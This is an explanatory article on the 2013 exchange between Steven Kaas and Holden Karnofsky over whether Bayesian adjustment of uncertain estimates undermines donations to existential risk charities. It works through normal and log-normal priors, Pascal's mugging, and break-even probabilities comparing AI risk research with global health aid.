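# Steven Kaas's "Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity" and the exchange with Holden Karnofsky

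## How Karnofsky corrects a high but uncertain estimate

Steven Kaas published "Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity" on 17 March 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making. He was replying to two 2011 blog posts by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do per dollar. The exchange concerns a question many donors face, which is how far to trust a high but uncertain estimate of a charity's value. One charity has a modest estimate backed by good evidence, because a given sum buys a known number of mosquito nets and researchers have measured how many deaths the nets prevent. Another has an estimate thousands of times higher, but it comes from multiplying one guess by another.

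Estimates are often very high and very uncertain for charities that work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future. Everyone alive is at stake, so even a slight reduction in the risk is worth many lives by these estimates. The figure is far higher if it also counts people not yet born, because space settlement could support a very large number of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the loss of those possible lives "astronomical waste".

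Kaas wrote the blog Black Belt Bayesian. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity working on risks from advanced AI, paid for his essay and had an interest in its conclusion. MIRI had announced its change of name from the Singularity Institute a few weeks earlier (MIRI 2013). Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director (*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*), supervised the project. Kaas said his task was to combine readers' comments on Karnofsky's argument into a response that brought out the argument's counterintuitive implications, or into whatever synthesis he thought accurate. Karnofsky was among those who gave him feedback.

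In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (18 August 2011), Karnofsky criticized a method he called explicit expected value, or EEV. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. A donor who follows EEV estimates the expected value of every charity and ranks them by the unadjusted figures. The donor may admit that the figures are rough, but concludes that this makes no difference because a rough figure can still be unbiased, as likely to be too low as too high.

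One of Karnofsky's examples came from global health. In 2010 Will Crouch (now William MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to effective charities, had defended a charity called Deworm the World. About 74% of its spending went to deworming programmes, which, according to a standard reference work, provided a year of healthy life for every $3.40. Even if the charity wasted the rest of its money, a year of healthy life would cost $3.40 divided by 0.74, or about $4.60, which was still better than most of the alternatives. This calculation allows for waste but not for the chance that the $3.40 figure is itself badly wrong.

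Karnofsky had several complaints about this way of choosing. It would require someone who could certainly save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit to let the child drown if they guessed wildly that $1,000 of medical research saves two lives. Charities would also learn to advertise their most promising theoretical figure and withhold anything that might lower it. Karnofsky started from these complaints and offered the mathematics to make them precise.

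### An invented charity with three possible returns

Kaas illustrated Karnofsky's point with a small example of his own before criticising it. A donor is considering giving to the Center for Inventing Metawidgets. The donor assigns a probability of 0.4999 to there being no such thing as a metawidget, which would make the return 0; 0.5 to metawidgets being modestly useful, say for repairing printers, for a return of 1; and 0.0001 to their doing something extraordinary, such as curing lung cancer, for a return of 100. These probabilities are the donor's prior, which is what the donor believes before seeing the estimate.

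The expected return on the prior alone is 0.51. The modest outcome contributes 0.5 of that and the extraordinary outcome 0.01, a ratio of 50 to 1.

An analyst studies metawidgets and gets the answer 100. This kind of analysis gives the true return half the time and otherwise fails, giving one of the three answers at random.

If the true return is 100, the chance of getting the answer 100 is one half plus a third of the other half, or two thirds. If the true return is 0 or 1, that answer can only come from a random pick, and the chance of this is one sixth. The answer is therefore four times as probable under the extraordinary hypothesis as under either of the others, and this factor is called the likelihood ratio. To apply Bayes's rule, the donor multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the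 posterior.

| True return | Prior probability | Contribution before | Chance of the answer 100 | Posterior probability | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4999 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.4998 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.4999 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 2/3 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The ratio of contributions has moved from 50:1 to 50:4, and the expected return has risen from 0.51 to about 0.54. A donor who took the analysis at face value would have expected a return of 100. Extraordinary returns were so rare to begin with that a method which fails half the time produces far more false estimates of 100 than true ones, even though the analyst was honest and not biased towards high answers.

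Better evidence would change the result. Three independent analyses of the same quality, all estimating 100, would have a combined likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. This would be enough for the extraordinary outcome to overtake the modest one, and would raise the expected return to about 1.13.

### The normal model

Karnofsky's favourite illustration was a choice between two restaurants. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one despite its lower average. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's score, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same adjustment lowers the new restaurant's average to 3.97 and the older one's only to 4.70.

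Charities have no review counts, so Karnofsky needed another measure of how much an estimate should change a donor's view. He used the estimate error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate around the true value. He assumed that the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics for him.

Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the estimate be x with error e. The posterior is another bell curve, with

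posterior mean = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/s² + 1/e²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). A vague estimate has a large variance, so it gets a small weight. Kaas and Karnofsky call this way of combining an estimate with a prior a Bayesian adjustment.

Karnofsky measured value in units of the prior's own spread. Zero stands for the average charity (he was not suggesting that the average charity achieves nothing) and 1 for a charity one standard deviation better, which puts it in the top 16%. The prior then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose someone estimates a charity's value at 10. The formula gives these results:

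| Estimate error | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.10 |

The estimate is unbiased and has the same midpoint in every row, so a donor following EEV would treat all six cases alike. But the adjusted value falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. In the bottom row the error is as large as the estimate, so an average charity lies only one standard deviation below the midpoint. Karnofsky wrote that such an estimate has practically no effect on one's final view.

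The method depends on having a prior, and Karnofsky admitted that one is hard to find. BeerAdvocate knew the average rating of all its beers, but it gave no reason for adding ten imaginary reviews rather than one or a hundred, and he recalled that its rankings had shifted dramatically when it changed the number. With charities, even the average is unknown. A deworming charity could be grouped with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charitable spending, and each grouping would give a different prior. Karnofsky declined to name a figure, but he rejected the reply that donors who know little may adopt a very vague prior and then take rough estimates more or less literally. His reason was that everyone has some experience of what actions usually achieve.

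### Why a higher estimate can be worth less

In his second post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* of November 2011, Karnofsky compared estimates of different sizes. For back-of-the-envelope calculations, which could easily be wrong altogether, he set the error equal to the estimate, so an estimate of 5 has an error of 5 and an estimate of 1,000 has an error of 1,000. Whatever its size, such an estimate leaves a 16% chance that the charity is average or worse.

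Call the estimate X. Its weight in the average is then 1/(X² + 1), and the adjusted value is

X / (X² + 1).

An estimate of 0.5 becomes 0.4. An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, the maximum. An estimate of 2 becomes 0.4, and one of 100 becomes only 0.01. The weight shrinks roughly with the square of X while the estimate grows only in proportion to X, so raising the estimate above 1 lowers the adjusted value.

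Ron Noble, a reader, found this strongly counterintuitive. Karnofsky answered that it matched how he already reacted to numbers. If he had calculated that mosquito nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have looked for his mistake instead of ordering more nets.

The downturn depends on the assumption about error. Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can, doubted that error should grow as fast as the estimate and suggested half of X, or the square root of X. Half of X changes little: the adjusted value becomes 4X/(X² + 4), which peaks at 1 when X is 2 and then falls. With the square root, it becomes X/(X + 1), which keeps rising as X grows but, with this prior, never reaches 1. Karnofsky replied that a rough guess should have the same chance of being worthless however large it is, which requires the error to grow in proportion to the estimate. His argument is stronger when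 the number really is a guess. Under the square-root rule, an estimate of 100 would lie ten standard deviations above zero, so a donor would be almost certain that a rough guess had at least the right sign.

More evidence raises the ceiling. If a donor has K independent estimates, all equal to X and all equally rough, their average has an error of X divided by the square root of K. The adjusted value becomes

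KX / (X² + K),

which peaks at half the square root of K, when X equals the square root of K. Two estimates bring the maximum to about 0.71, four bring it to 1, and a hundred to 5. When K is large compared with X², the result is close to X, and the donor can nearly take the estimate literally. When K is small, the size of the estimate hardly helps. Take a charity with a single rough estimate of 10 and another with four independent estimates of 2. The formula values the charity with the estimate of 10 at 0.10 and the charity with the estimates of 2 at 1.0, which is ten times as much.

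Karnofsky wrote that where information is poor, a donor does better to improve the information than to refine the calculation. Commissioning more calculations is not enough, because they tend to draw on the same data and make the same simplifications, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, any number of estimates is worth less than two independent ones. Karnofsky recommended examining a charity from as many angles as possible and looking for claims it makes about itself that could prove false, which he compared to investigative journalism. GiveWell had for some time required only that a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness exceed a certain level, and paid little attention to differences above it. Its staff had also recently found major problems in one of the most prominent collections of estimates for aid, which lent some support to the warning about rough numbers.

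### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a researcher at MIRI, introduced the most extreme case of a large claim on thin evidence. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The story is almost certainly false, but the stranger can raise the number of deaths far faster than the story loses plausibility. The tiny probability multiplied by the vast number of deaths then outweighs everything else the victim cares about. Yudkowsky did not think the victim should pay, but it troubled him that he could not say which rule of reasoning forbade it.

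Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the case into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a bargain. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. He puts the chance that the mugger can and will use magic to help him at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days, which is more than the one day the wallet is worth to him. The term "Pascal's mugging" covers only cases that combine a vast payoff with a tiny probability, but according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misapply it to anything with high stakes.

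In a note to the LessWrong copy of GiveWell's August post, Karnofsky presented his model as a solution to the mugger problem that, as far as he knew, nobody had proposed before. If the mugger claims a value of X, a careful person might assume a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless. That leaves 0.0001X, which for a claim of a million is still 100, far more than any ordinary good deed on this scale. Because the discount is a fixed fraction, the mugger can offset it by claiming a larger number. In Karnofsky's normal model, the claim's error is as large as the claim, so its adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X. A claim of a million is then worth about one millionth, and a larger claim is worth even less.

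Karnofsky also criticized donors who sense that an estimate is too high and multiply it by 10% or 1% to be safe, without basing the size of the discount on how rough the estimate is or how far it is from normal. He had met many people who argued that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones to support, since the stakes were so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He listed this argument alongside Pascal's Mugging. In his model, the mugger's argument fails because the model assumes a bell curve that makes very large values practically impossible from the start, and whether that is a good reason to reject the argument is a separate question.

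### What Karnofsky did not claim

The August post objected to taking expected-value estimates literally, but several early readers thought it attacked maximising expected value. In the comments under GiveWell's post, Ord distinguished choosing the option with the highest expected value from calculating that value properly, and pointed out that Karnofsky's criticism applied only to the calculation. Karnofsky agreed. He gave with the aim of doing the most expected good and described himself as neutral about risk.

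Amodei thought this made the disagreement sound smaller than it was. He read Karnofsky as accepting expected value as a goal but rejecting it as a procedure, because the quantities are too hard to compute and rules of thumb often come closer to the right answer. He compared the explicit calculation to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but infeasible.

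Karnofsky also did not want donors to run every charity through the formula. He believed that people form priors from a great deal of experience they cannot put into words, and that a formal prior, limited to what they can name and justify, may be less accurate than an honest intuition. He recognized that people could use intuition as an excuse to believe what they like, and hoped that stating intuitions openly would let others challenge them. Amodei said that he had meant the mathematics to show why raw estimates mislead, and that using it to produce precise corrected figures would be much harder. Karnofsky had more confidence in his intuitions than in the model, and wrote that he would probably go on opposing EEV even if the model turned out to be flawed. His position is therefore harder to refute or test than the equations alone.

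Karnofsky's posts don't judge existential risk charities in general. He rejected one argument for them, that any imaginable probability of success would make them the best choice, and said at the time that his views on the cause itself were outside the scope of the post. But a donor who applies his model literally would value every enormous, poorly supported estimate at close to nothing, and many LessWrong readers could see that existential risk charities had estimates of that kind.

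Kaas makes three claims in reply. First, the adjustment is not fully Bayesian, because it starts from a single summary number. If the person who produced that number had already allowed for the rarity of high returns, the donor will count the same prior twice. Second, existential risk charities are a poor choice in Karnofsky's models only because the priors treat returns that high as virtually impossible. Third, nothing we know, from past experience or any other source, justifies such an extreme prior.

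## Checking how low the prior must be to reverse the choice

If a Bayesian adjustment reverses a donor's choice between two charities, the donor can check the adjustment against Kaas's first two claims, which concern double counting and extreme priors.

### Discounting the same doubt twice

Karnofsky's formula works only on a raw measurement that doesn't already include a prior. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), Kaas quotes LessWrong reader Oscar Cunningham, who said donors should adjust an estimate only to the extent that their priors differ from the estimator's.

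Suppose an analyst and a donor share Karnofsky's normal prior. The analyst measures a charity at 10 with an error of 1, adjusts this to 5 and reports the adjusted figure. The donor should accept it. If the donor mistakes it for a raw measurement with an error of 1 and adjusts it again, it drops to 2.5.

In practice the overlap is usually partial. An analyst may share the donor's low opinion of how well charities are run, but not the donor's other doubts. Or the analyst may have quietly dropped a line of reasoning because its result looked too good to be true. Kaas mentions that people could remedy this by telling each other their likelihood ratios instead of their conclusions, but concedes that this is often impractical when there are many hypotheses.

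Karnofsky replied in the comments that he had never advised discounting twice for the same reason. He would include some doubts in the calculation, such as the knowledge that only 10% of studies of a certain kind can be replicated, and leave others to the adjustment, such as how unlikely it generally is that any particular action is the best one available. This avoids double counting as long as the donor keeps track of which doubts the calculation already includes. Kaas's case did not depend on this objection. He thought that an intuitive adjustment might well be better than taking the estimate at face value, and that the choice of prior could matter far more than some double counting.

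### What the normal prior rules out

In the normal model, the probability density ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10⁻²² times the density at the centre. Kaas says this "might as well be zero". The rough estimate of 10 with an error of 10, which the formula cuts to 0.10, is only 1.65 times as probable if the true value is 10 as if it is 0. Multiplying odds of 10⁻²² by 1.65 makes no practical difference, so the choice of prior nearly settles the conclusion before anyone looks at the charity.

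The case with an error of 1 is also odd because the formula gives 5, which is five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the estimate. Yudkowsky pointed out that a prior and an estimate should almost never be so far apart. If both assumptions were right, an estimate of 10 or more would occur less than once in a trillion attempts. A donor who gets one has good reason to doubt the prior or the stated error, and little reason to accept 5.

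Kaas agrees with Karnofsky that independent lines of evidence help, but says their value depends on their total strength, so one observation with a likelihood ratio of four is as strong as two independent ones with a ratio of two each. Repeated observations of one step in a plan also have limited use if the other steps stay uncertain. For example, repeatedly counting mosquito nets at the warehouse does not show whether families sleep under them.

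Karnofsky denied that his prior made any particular event so improbable, because he meant it to cover everything an action leads to, including aid's effects on the far future. But the calculations in his posts use the narrow bell curve, and their results depend on it.

### Trying a log-normal prior

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, makes extraordinary charities more likely. GiveWell's August post had said the analysis could extend to this case if applied to the logarithms. Guy Srinivasan, another LessWrong reader, objected that the graphs would then look different and the conclusion would be weaker.

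His objection concerns averages. Suppose a charity is equally likely to be worth 1 or 10,000. In powers of ten, the logarithms are 0 and 4. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a value of 100, but the expected value is about 5,000. Averaging the logarithms and converting back therefore gives too low an answer. If the natural logarithm of a value has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected value is

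exp(μ + σ²/2).

Kaas makes the same point but gives the correction as half of σ, when it should be half of σ squared. The error doesn't affect his example, where σ is 1 and both versions multiply the value by 1.65. It would matter for a wider curve, such as one with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). There σ is about 2.3, and the correct multiplier is 14, while Kaas's version gives about 3.

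Karnofsky answered that he had rerun his analysis with log-normal distributions and the correct formula, and that the picture "didn't change much". He gave no figures in his comment. The example that follows is a new calculation for this report.

A donor knows that charity A is worth 100 times as much as the median charity. An analyst estimates that charity B is worth a million times as much as the median. The table shows B's value after adjustment, as a multiple of the median charity's, for two priors and three sizes of error. An error of three orders of magnitude means that B's true value could easily be a thousand or a billion times the median.

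| Error, in orders of magnitude | Midpoint, prior one order wide | Expected value, prior one order wide | Expected value, prior two orders wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,800 | 530,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 130 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 43 | 110,000 |

When the prior is one order of magnitude wide, B still beats A if the error is one or two orders, and loses only if it is three. The result for two orders depends on Srinivasan's correction, because a donor who looked at the midpoint of 16 would choose A, while the expected value of 130 favours B.

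Karnofsky's answer is also partly right. B's value has fallen from a million to 130 in that row, which is a severe adjustment. His finding that a higher estimate can be worth less also holds. If the error in orders of magnitude always equals the estimate in orders of magnitude, the adjusted value peaks at about 22, for an estimate of roughly 500, and then declines. But it declines towards 14, the value of the average charity under this prior, rather than towards zero as in the normal model, so the penalty for a very high estimate is much milder.

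Under the prior two orders of magnitude wide, B is worth 110,000 even with the largest error, which seems to decide the choice in its favor. The same prior also makes the average charity worth about 40,000 median ones, because a few extraordinary charities pull the average up. A donor who believed this should prefer a charity picked at random to A, a strange implication of the kind Karnofsky worried wide priors have.

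With an error of three orders of magnitude, B overtakes A once the prior's standard deviation exceeds 1.12 orders. Above 1.32 orders, a random charity also overtakes A. Few donors could say with any confidence whether their own prior's standard deviation is above or below these thresholds, so in this example they cannot choose by calculation alone.

### Betting that the estimate is right

Kaas avoided choosing a distribution by treating each estimate as an all-or-nothing bet. The charity either achieves what the estimate claims or achieves nothing. If the donor gives the estimate a probability p of being right, the charity's expected value is p times the claim, and it matches an alternative when

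p = value of the alternative ÷ value claimed.

This is the break-even probability. A donor should prefer the alternative only if p is lower.

The donor's p already takes the evidence into account, so the prior must be even lower than the break-even probability to reverse the choice. Suppose the break-even probability is 1 in 10,000, and a charity that deserves a very high estimate is 100 times as likely to receive one as a charity that does not. The prior would then have to be below about 1 in a million. Kaas expected this likelihood ratio to be large. Most charities are local, and nobody produces plausible calculations showing that they are extremely effective, so a donor can infer little from their large number about the few charities that have such calculations.

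The test has two weaknesses. It gives a threshold for p, but p may have to fall as the claimed benefit grows. Otherwise anyone could win the donation by claiming a larger benefit, as in Pascal's mugging. The test also assumes that the worst outcome is zero. A commenter, private_messaging, objected that people cause the risk from AI, so funding the wrong group could increase it. If the possible harm is as large as the claimed benefit, the donor has to subtract the probability of harm from p. Kaas accepted that he had not dealt with this and had limited his argument to basically competent groups. He reported a suggestion from Carl Shulman, who had commented on his draft, to use one variable for whether a charity helps or harms and another for the scale of its effects.

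Kaas first tried the test on asteroid tracking. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, or a one-in-a-million chance per century. He assumed that such an impact would kill everyone and that smaller ones would kill nobody. Removing the risk for a century would then save about 10,000 present lives on average, along with one millionth of humanity's future. Astronomers had ruled out an imminent impact of this size for roughly $100 million. That comes to one present life, plus one ten-billionth (10⁻¹⁰) of the future, for every $10,000.

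Tracking an asteroid doesn't deflect it, and a deflection mission would have cost extra. But the chance of needing one was only one in a million, so even a $100 trillion mission would have added just $100 million to the expected cost.

Kaas put the cost of saving a life through international aid at $1,000, so $10,000 would save ten people. Aid does more good than asteroid tracking if only people alive today count, but asteroid tracking does more good if humanity's whole future matters about ten times as much as everyone now alive. People who accept the astronomical waste argument think it matters vastly more. Kaas added that future programmes would probably achieve less for the money.

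### Salamon's eight lives per dollar

For AI risk, Kaas used a figure from Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute. In her talk "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation", she said that $100 of funding would save "something like 800 lives", or about eight lives per dollar, counting only people alive today. She gave the talk at the Singularity Summit in New York on 3–4 October 2009. Ross reproduces the summit's programme in *Singularity Summit 2009*.

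Much of the talk argued that people should write down rough estimates before making important decisions. Yudkowsky later went through the video and listed the steps in hers:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds advanced AI | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% |
| People manage to build the safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is the reason they manage it | 30% |
| All four together | about 7% |

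The 7% is the chance that current work saves humanity. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) mistook it for the chance that AI would end the world, which would be 64% based on the first two steps alone. Seven per cent of 7 billion people is about 490 million lives. If Salamon reached eight lives per dollar by simple division, she was assuming the work would cost about $60 million in total.

Her calculation already includes the chance that the work fails, so a donor who multiplies eight lives by 7% because the work will probably fail counts that chance twice. The probability p should be the chance that the calculation itself is sound.

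*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a LessWrong post inspired by the talk, applied Salamon's figures only to a world in which intelligence turns out to be conceptually simple. The post gave that world a 20% chance, which reduced her 7% to 1.4%. It gave a 60% chance to a world in which AI is messy and develops slowly, and warned that work suited to one world could do harm in the other. One commenter complained that statements such as "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" had no content.

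Yudkowsky found the first two figures suspicious because they seemed chosen to sound reasonable. But he thought that 30% for current work was arguably too low, since he expected that even if MIRI failed and somebody else succeeded, MIRI would have contributed to that success. He added that people start internet companies at odds of 7%, so the argument did not rely on a tiny probability.

Private_messaging answered that having something to do with the success isn't enough. The calculation requires that humanity survives if donors fund the work and dies if they don't. An organisation that had not yet done anything impressive in another field should get a very low probability of making that difference, and the calculation should use the donor's probability, not the organisation's. This is the better argument, because if others would have solved the problem a few years later and still in time,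 MIRI's influence on them would have saved nobody.

Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but said that the bargain seemed robust. She thought the figure might be about ten times lower if AI developed gradually. She later withdrew the claim of robustness and said that her estimate of what a donation achieves had fallen but was still high.

Kaas rounded Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar to ten cents per life. Aid at $1,000 per life is 10,000 times as expensive, so the estimate needs only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right to match it, even if future generations count for nothing. Kaas guessed that Salamon's figure was too high, but not by four orders of magnitude. He also acknowledged that the comparison was uneven, because the aid charities deliver things like mosquito nets, while Salamon's estimate was for research into what ought to be done.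 He suspected that this difference explained most of the gap.

### The break-even point at current prices

Saving a life through aid costs more than Kaas assumed. In 2009 GiveWell had expected one health charity, VillageReach, to save lives for under $1,000 each. GiveWell (2026) reports directing $427 million in its 2025 metrics year to programmes that it expects to save an additional 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life. This figure probably overstates the cost, because the money also paid for other benefits. About 71% of it went to programmes outside GiveWell's list of top charities, including iron fortification and water quality. For the top charities alone, *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*, a 2025 forum post, cites GiveWell's range of $3,500 to $5,500. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* gives a 2024 estimate of about $3,000 for one of the cheapest programmes,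 preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria.

Salamon's estimate is easier to justify if aid costs more. The last column of the table shows the threshold if the work on AI costs about $6 billion instead of $60 million, which reduces her figure to 0.08 lives per dollar.

| Cost of saving a life through aid | Break-even probability at 8 lives per dollar | Break-even probability at 0.08 lives per dollar |
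|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (Kaas's figure) | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 80 |
| $3,000 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 240 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400 |

The asteroid comparison also changes. At $5,000 per life, $10,000 of aid saves two people instead of ten, so asteroid tracking does as much good as aid if humanity's whole future matters about as much as everyone now alive.

The cost of saving a life through aid may keep rising, because new funding could use up the cheapest opportunities. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, writes that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving expects significant increases in funding for the kinds of programmes GiveWell recommends.

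Governments apply a much easier test. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value an existing life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. The $10 million figure is about 2,000 times what GiveWell's programmes spend to save a life. A project that reduced AI risk for $1 million per present life saved would be a bargain for the US government. It would be a poor choice for a donor who could buy malaria medicine instead, unless the donor also counted future generations.

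Small corrections to Salamon's probabilities do not affect the result much. Replacing her 7% with 1.4% raises the threshold from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 8,000. A critic who changed only the four probabilities would have to cut each by a factor of about 14 to bring her estimate down to the level of aid at $5,000 per life. The estimate is more vulnerable to other errors, such as greatly underestimating the total cost or overlooking a real chance that the work makes AI more dangerous.

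## Checking whether so low a prior is justified

Kaas's third claim in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* is that nobody has good reason to accept a prior low enough to favour aid. He treats this as the core of the controversy.

### Grounds for expecting little

Karnofsky relied mainly on everyday experience of what actions achieve. In GiveWell's August post, he granted that a prior based on this experience should be wide, but thought it would still be informative compared with a rough estimate that had an even larger error.

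Kaas doubted that such experience extends to efforts on a global scale. People notice the results they can trace to themselves, which are mostly small, and nobody has watched an effect outlast a human lifetime. He gave the example of someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere. They may reasonably expect the first swan they see in the southern hemisphere to be white, but they can't put the chance of another colour at one in a million, because swans there may differ. Likewise, a million inefficient charities, most of them for animals, are weak evidence about international aid. Kaas's objection limits how confident a sceptic can be, but it gives no reason to expect high returns.

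Karnofsky's second reason was more relevant to the case. In a reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead under GiveWell's November post, he wrote that rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, but few of these had worked out. He was therefore sceptical of claims like a "1% chance of saving the world". GiveWell's research had given him the same impression, since its staff found more unwarranted optimism in estimates the more they examined them.

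Kaas suggested that this list might include religious promises about the afterlife, schemes for permanent social change and attempts to intervene in nuclear arms races. He replied that a few failures are only moderate evidence. If projects of some kind each have a 10% chance of visible success, five in a row will fail 59% of the time. A run of failures would have to reach 88 before it was 10,000 times as likely if such projects never succeed as if 10% of them do. Even then, it would be too strong to conclude that they never succeed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a run of results, would give the next project a 1 in 90 chance. That is a ninefold discount from 10%, while Kaas's comparison between AI research and aid called for a discount of about 10,000. The record may be stronger evidence against the claimed benefits, since a project can succeed and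 still do far less good than its supporters predicted.

Karnofsky also believed that philanthropy has some mechanisms for efficiency, weaker than he would like but strong enough to make him doubt a very large claim. Kaas compared this to the joke that a $20 bill on the ground can't be real because somebody would have picked it up. By this reasoning, donors should by now have used up the cheapest ways to reduce AI risk and driven the returns down to those of asteroid tracking.

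Kaas offered several reasons why others might not already have acted on AI risk. Experts disagreed about whether the risk existed, understanding it required knowledge of many academic fields, and the idea sounded absurd. Work on small asteroids also helps with large ones, whereas defences against unintelligent viruses do little about human-level AI. He conceded that all these facts are also evidence that there is no problem. But the argument from the $20 bill is weaker for charity than for money, because a person who finds a neglected charity can't keep the gains.

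### Successes that a normal prior rules out

In a comment on GiveWell's November post, Shulman objected that a normal prior conflicts with what charities have already achieved. Vaccination in the developing world appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich countries. Under a normal prior, the chance that a charity lies more than four standard deviations above the median is one in tens of thousands, and the chance that it lies more than seven above is one in hundreds of billions. Someone with this prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination or Norman Borlaug's work on the Green Revolution did far more good than usual, because a hoax or a systematic error would always be a more likely explanation. A donor with this prior would also gain little from GiveWell's research and could just as well spread their money across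 all charities.

Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable, but found a log-normal one defensible. The vaccination example doesn't refute a log-normal prior. If its standard deviation is one order of magnitude, a charity 100 times better than the median is two standard deviations out, and about one charity in 44 is at least that good. Ord thought even this tail was too thin to account for smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution. He added that a log-normal prior assigns zero probability to charities that do harm.

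Shulman's other objection, which he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument", was also aimed at log-normal priors:

1. If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a lasting advanced civilization, then some charitable work is immensely cost-effective, because it protects a vast number of future lives. Asteroid tracking is an example.
2. Under a normal or log-normal prior, it is overwhelmingly probable that no charity is immensely cost-effective.
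3. Therefore humanity is almost certainly doomed to early extinction, stagnation or an otherwise cramped future.

Shulman found the conclusion implausible and blamed the prior. He thought intuitions about charities shouldn't be enough to predict the fate of humanity. A log-normal prior doesn't avoid the problem. If its standard deviation is one order of magnitude, a project ten billion times as valuable as the median is ten standard deviations out and has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Shulman imagined people living through the colonization of the galaxy, with blueprints, historical records and travellers from other stars as evidence. Anyone who held such a prior would have to conclude that they had gone insane or that a conspiracy had faked the evidence.

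Karnofsky replied in 2013 that a person can accept his prior and still expect humanity to survive. The risk of extinction may be low. If it is high, a donation to one of today's charities may still be unable to reduce it, because perhaps only many scattered actions, a charity in the far future, or a few projects that are sure to find funding anyway can do so. He thought it begged the question to assume that the risk is high and that only one existing charity, short of money, can reduce it.

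A low risk does not justify the prior. The asteroid risk in Kaas's example was only one in a million per century, and removing it would still be immensely valuable if the future is large enough. A better point is that if governments would have paid for asteroid tracking anyway, a donor's extra dollar achieved little, however valuable the programme was. But this makes it only plausible that today's donations have no immensely valuable effect, while a thin-tailed prior implies that this is nearly certain. Beckstead blocked the argument differently, by including indirect effects in the prior.

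Kaas proposed a test of whether donors really hold a prior low enough to cancel the stakes. Donors imagine a magic coin that always lands heads if astronomical waste is real and preventable, and is otherwise fair. Each head doubles the odds that the waste is real and preventable. If dozens of heads in a row would change their minds, their prior was not that low. Three dozen heads multiply the odds by about 69 billion, so a donor who would then reach even odds started at about 1 in 69 billion. Overcoming odds of 10²² to one against, the ratio of densities in Karnofsky's normal model, would take about 73 heads.

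The coin example works best against priors that are meant to cancel the value of the whole future. A donor who counts only people alive today could be convinced by 36 heads and still have good reason to prefer aid, because 1 in 69 billion is far below the break-even probability of 1 in 10,000.

### How fast the tail must fall

Karnofsky's general answer to his critics was that every model breaks down somewhere, and that nobody had proposed a better one with different implications. He thought the crucial question was whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. If it does, he expected his conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior, and otherwise he expected strange and problematic results.

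Kaas tried a power law whose tail does fall faster. Let X be the number of lives a charity saves per million dollars, with a minimum of 10 and an exponent of 1.5. The share of charities that save at least X lives is then

(10/X)^1.5.

One charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives, the number Kaas took as the claim for international aid. One in a million saves at least 100,000 lives, his figure for existential risk reduction.

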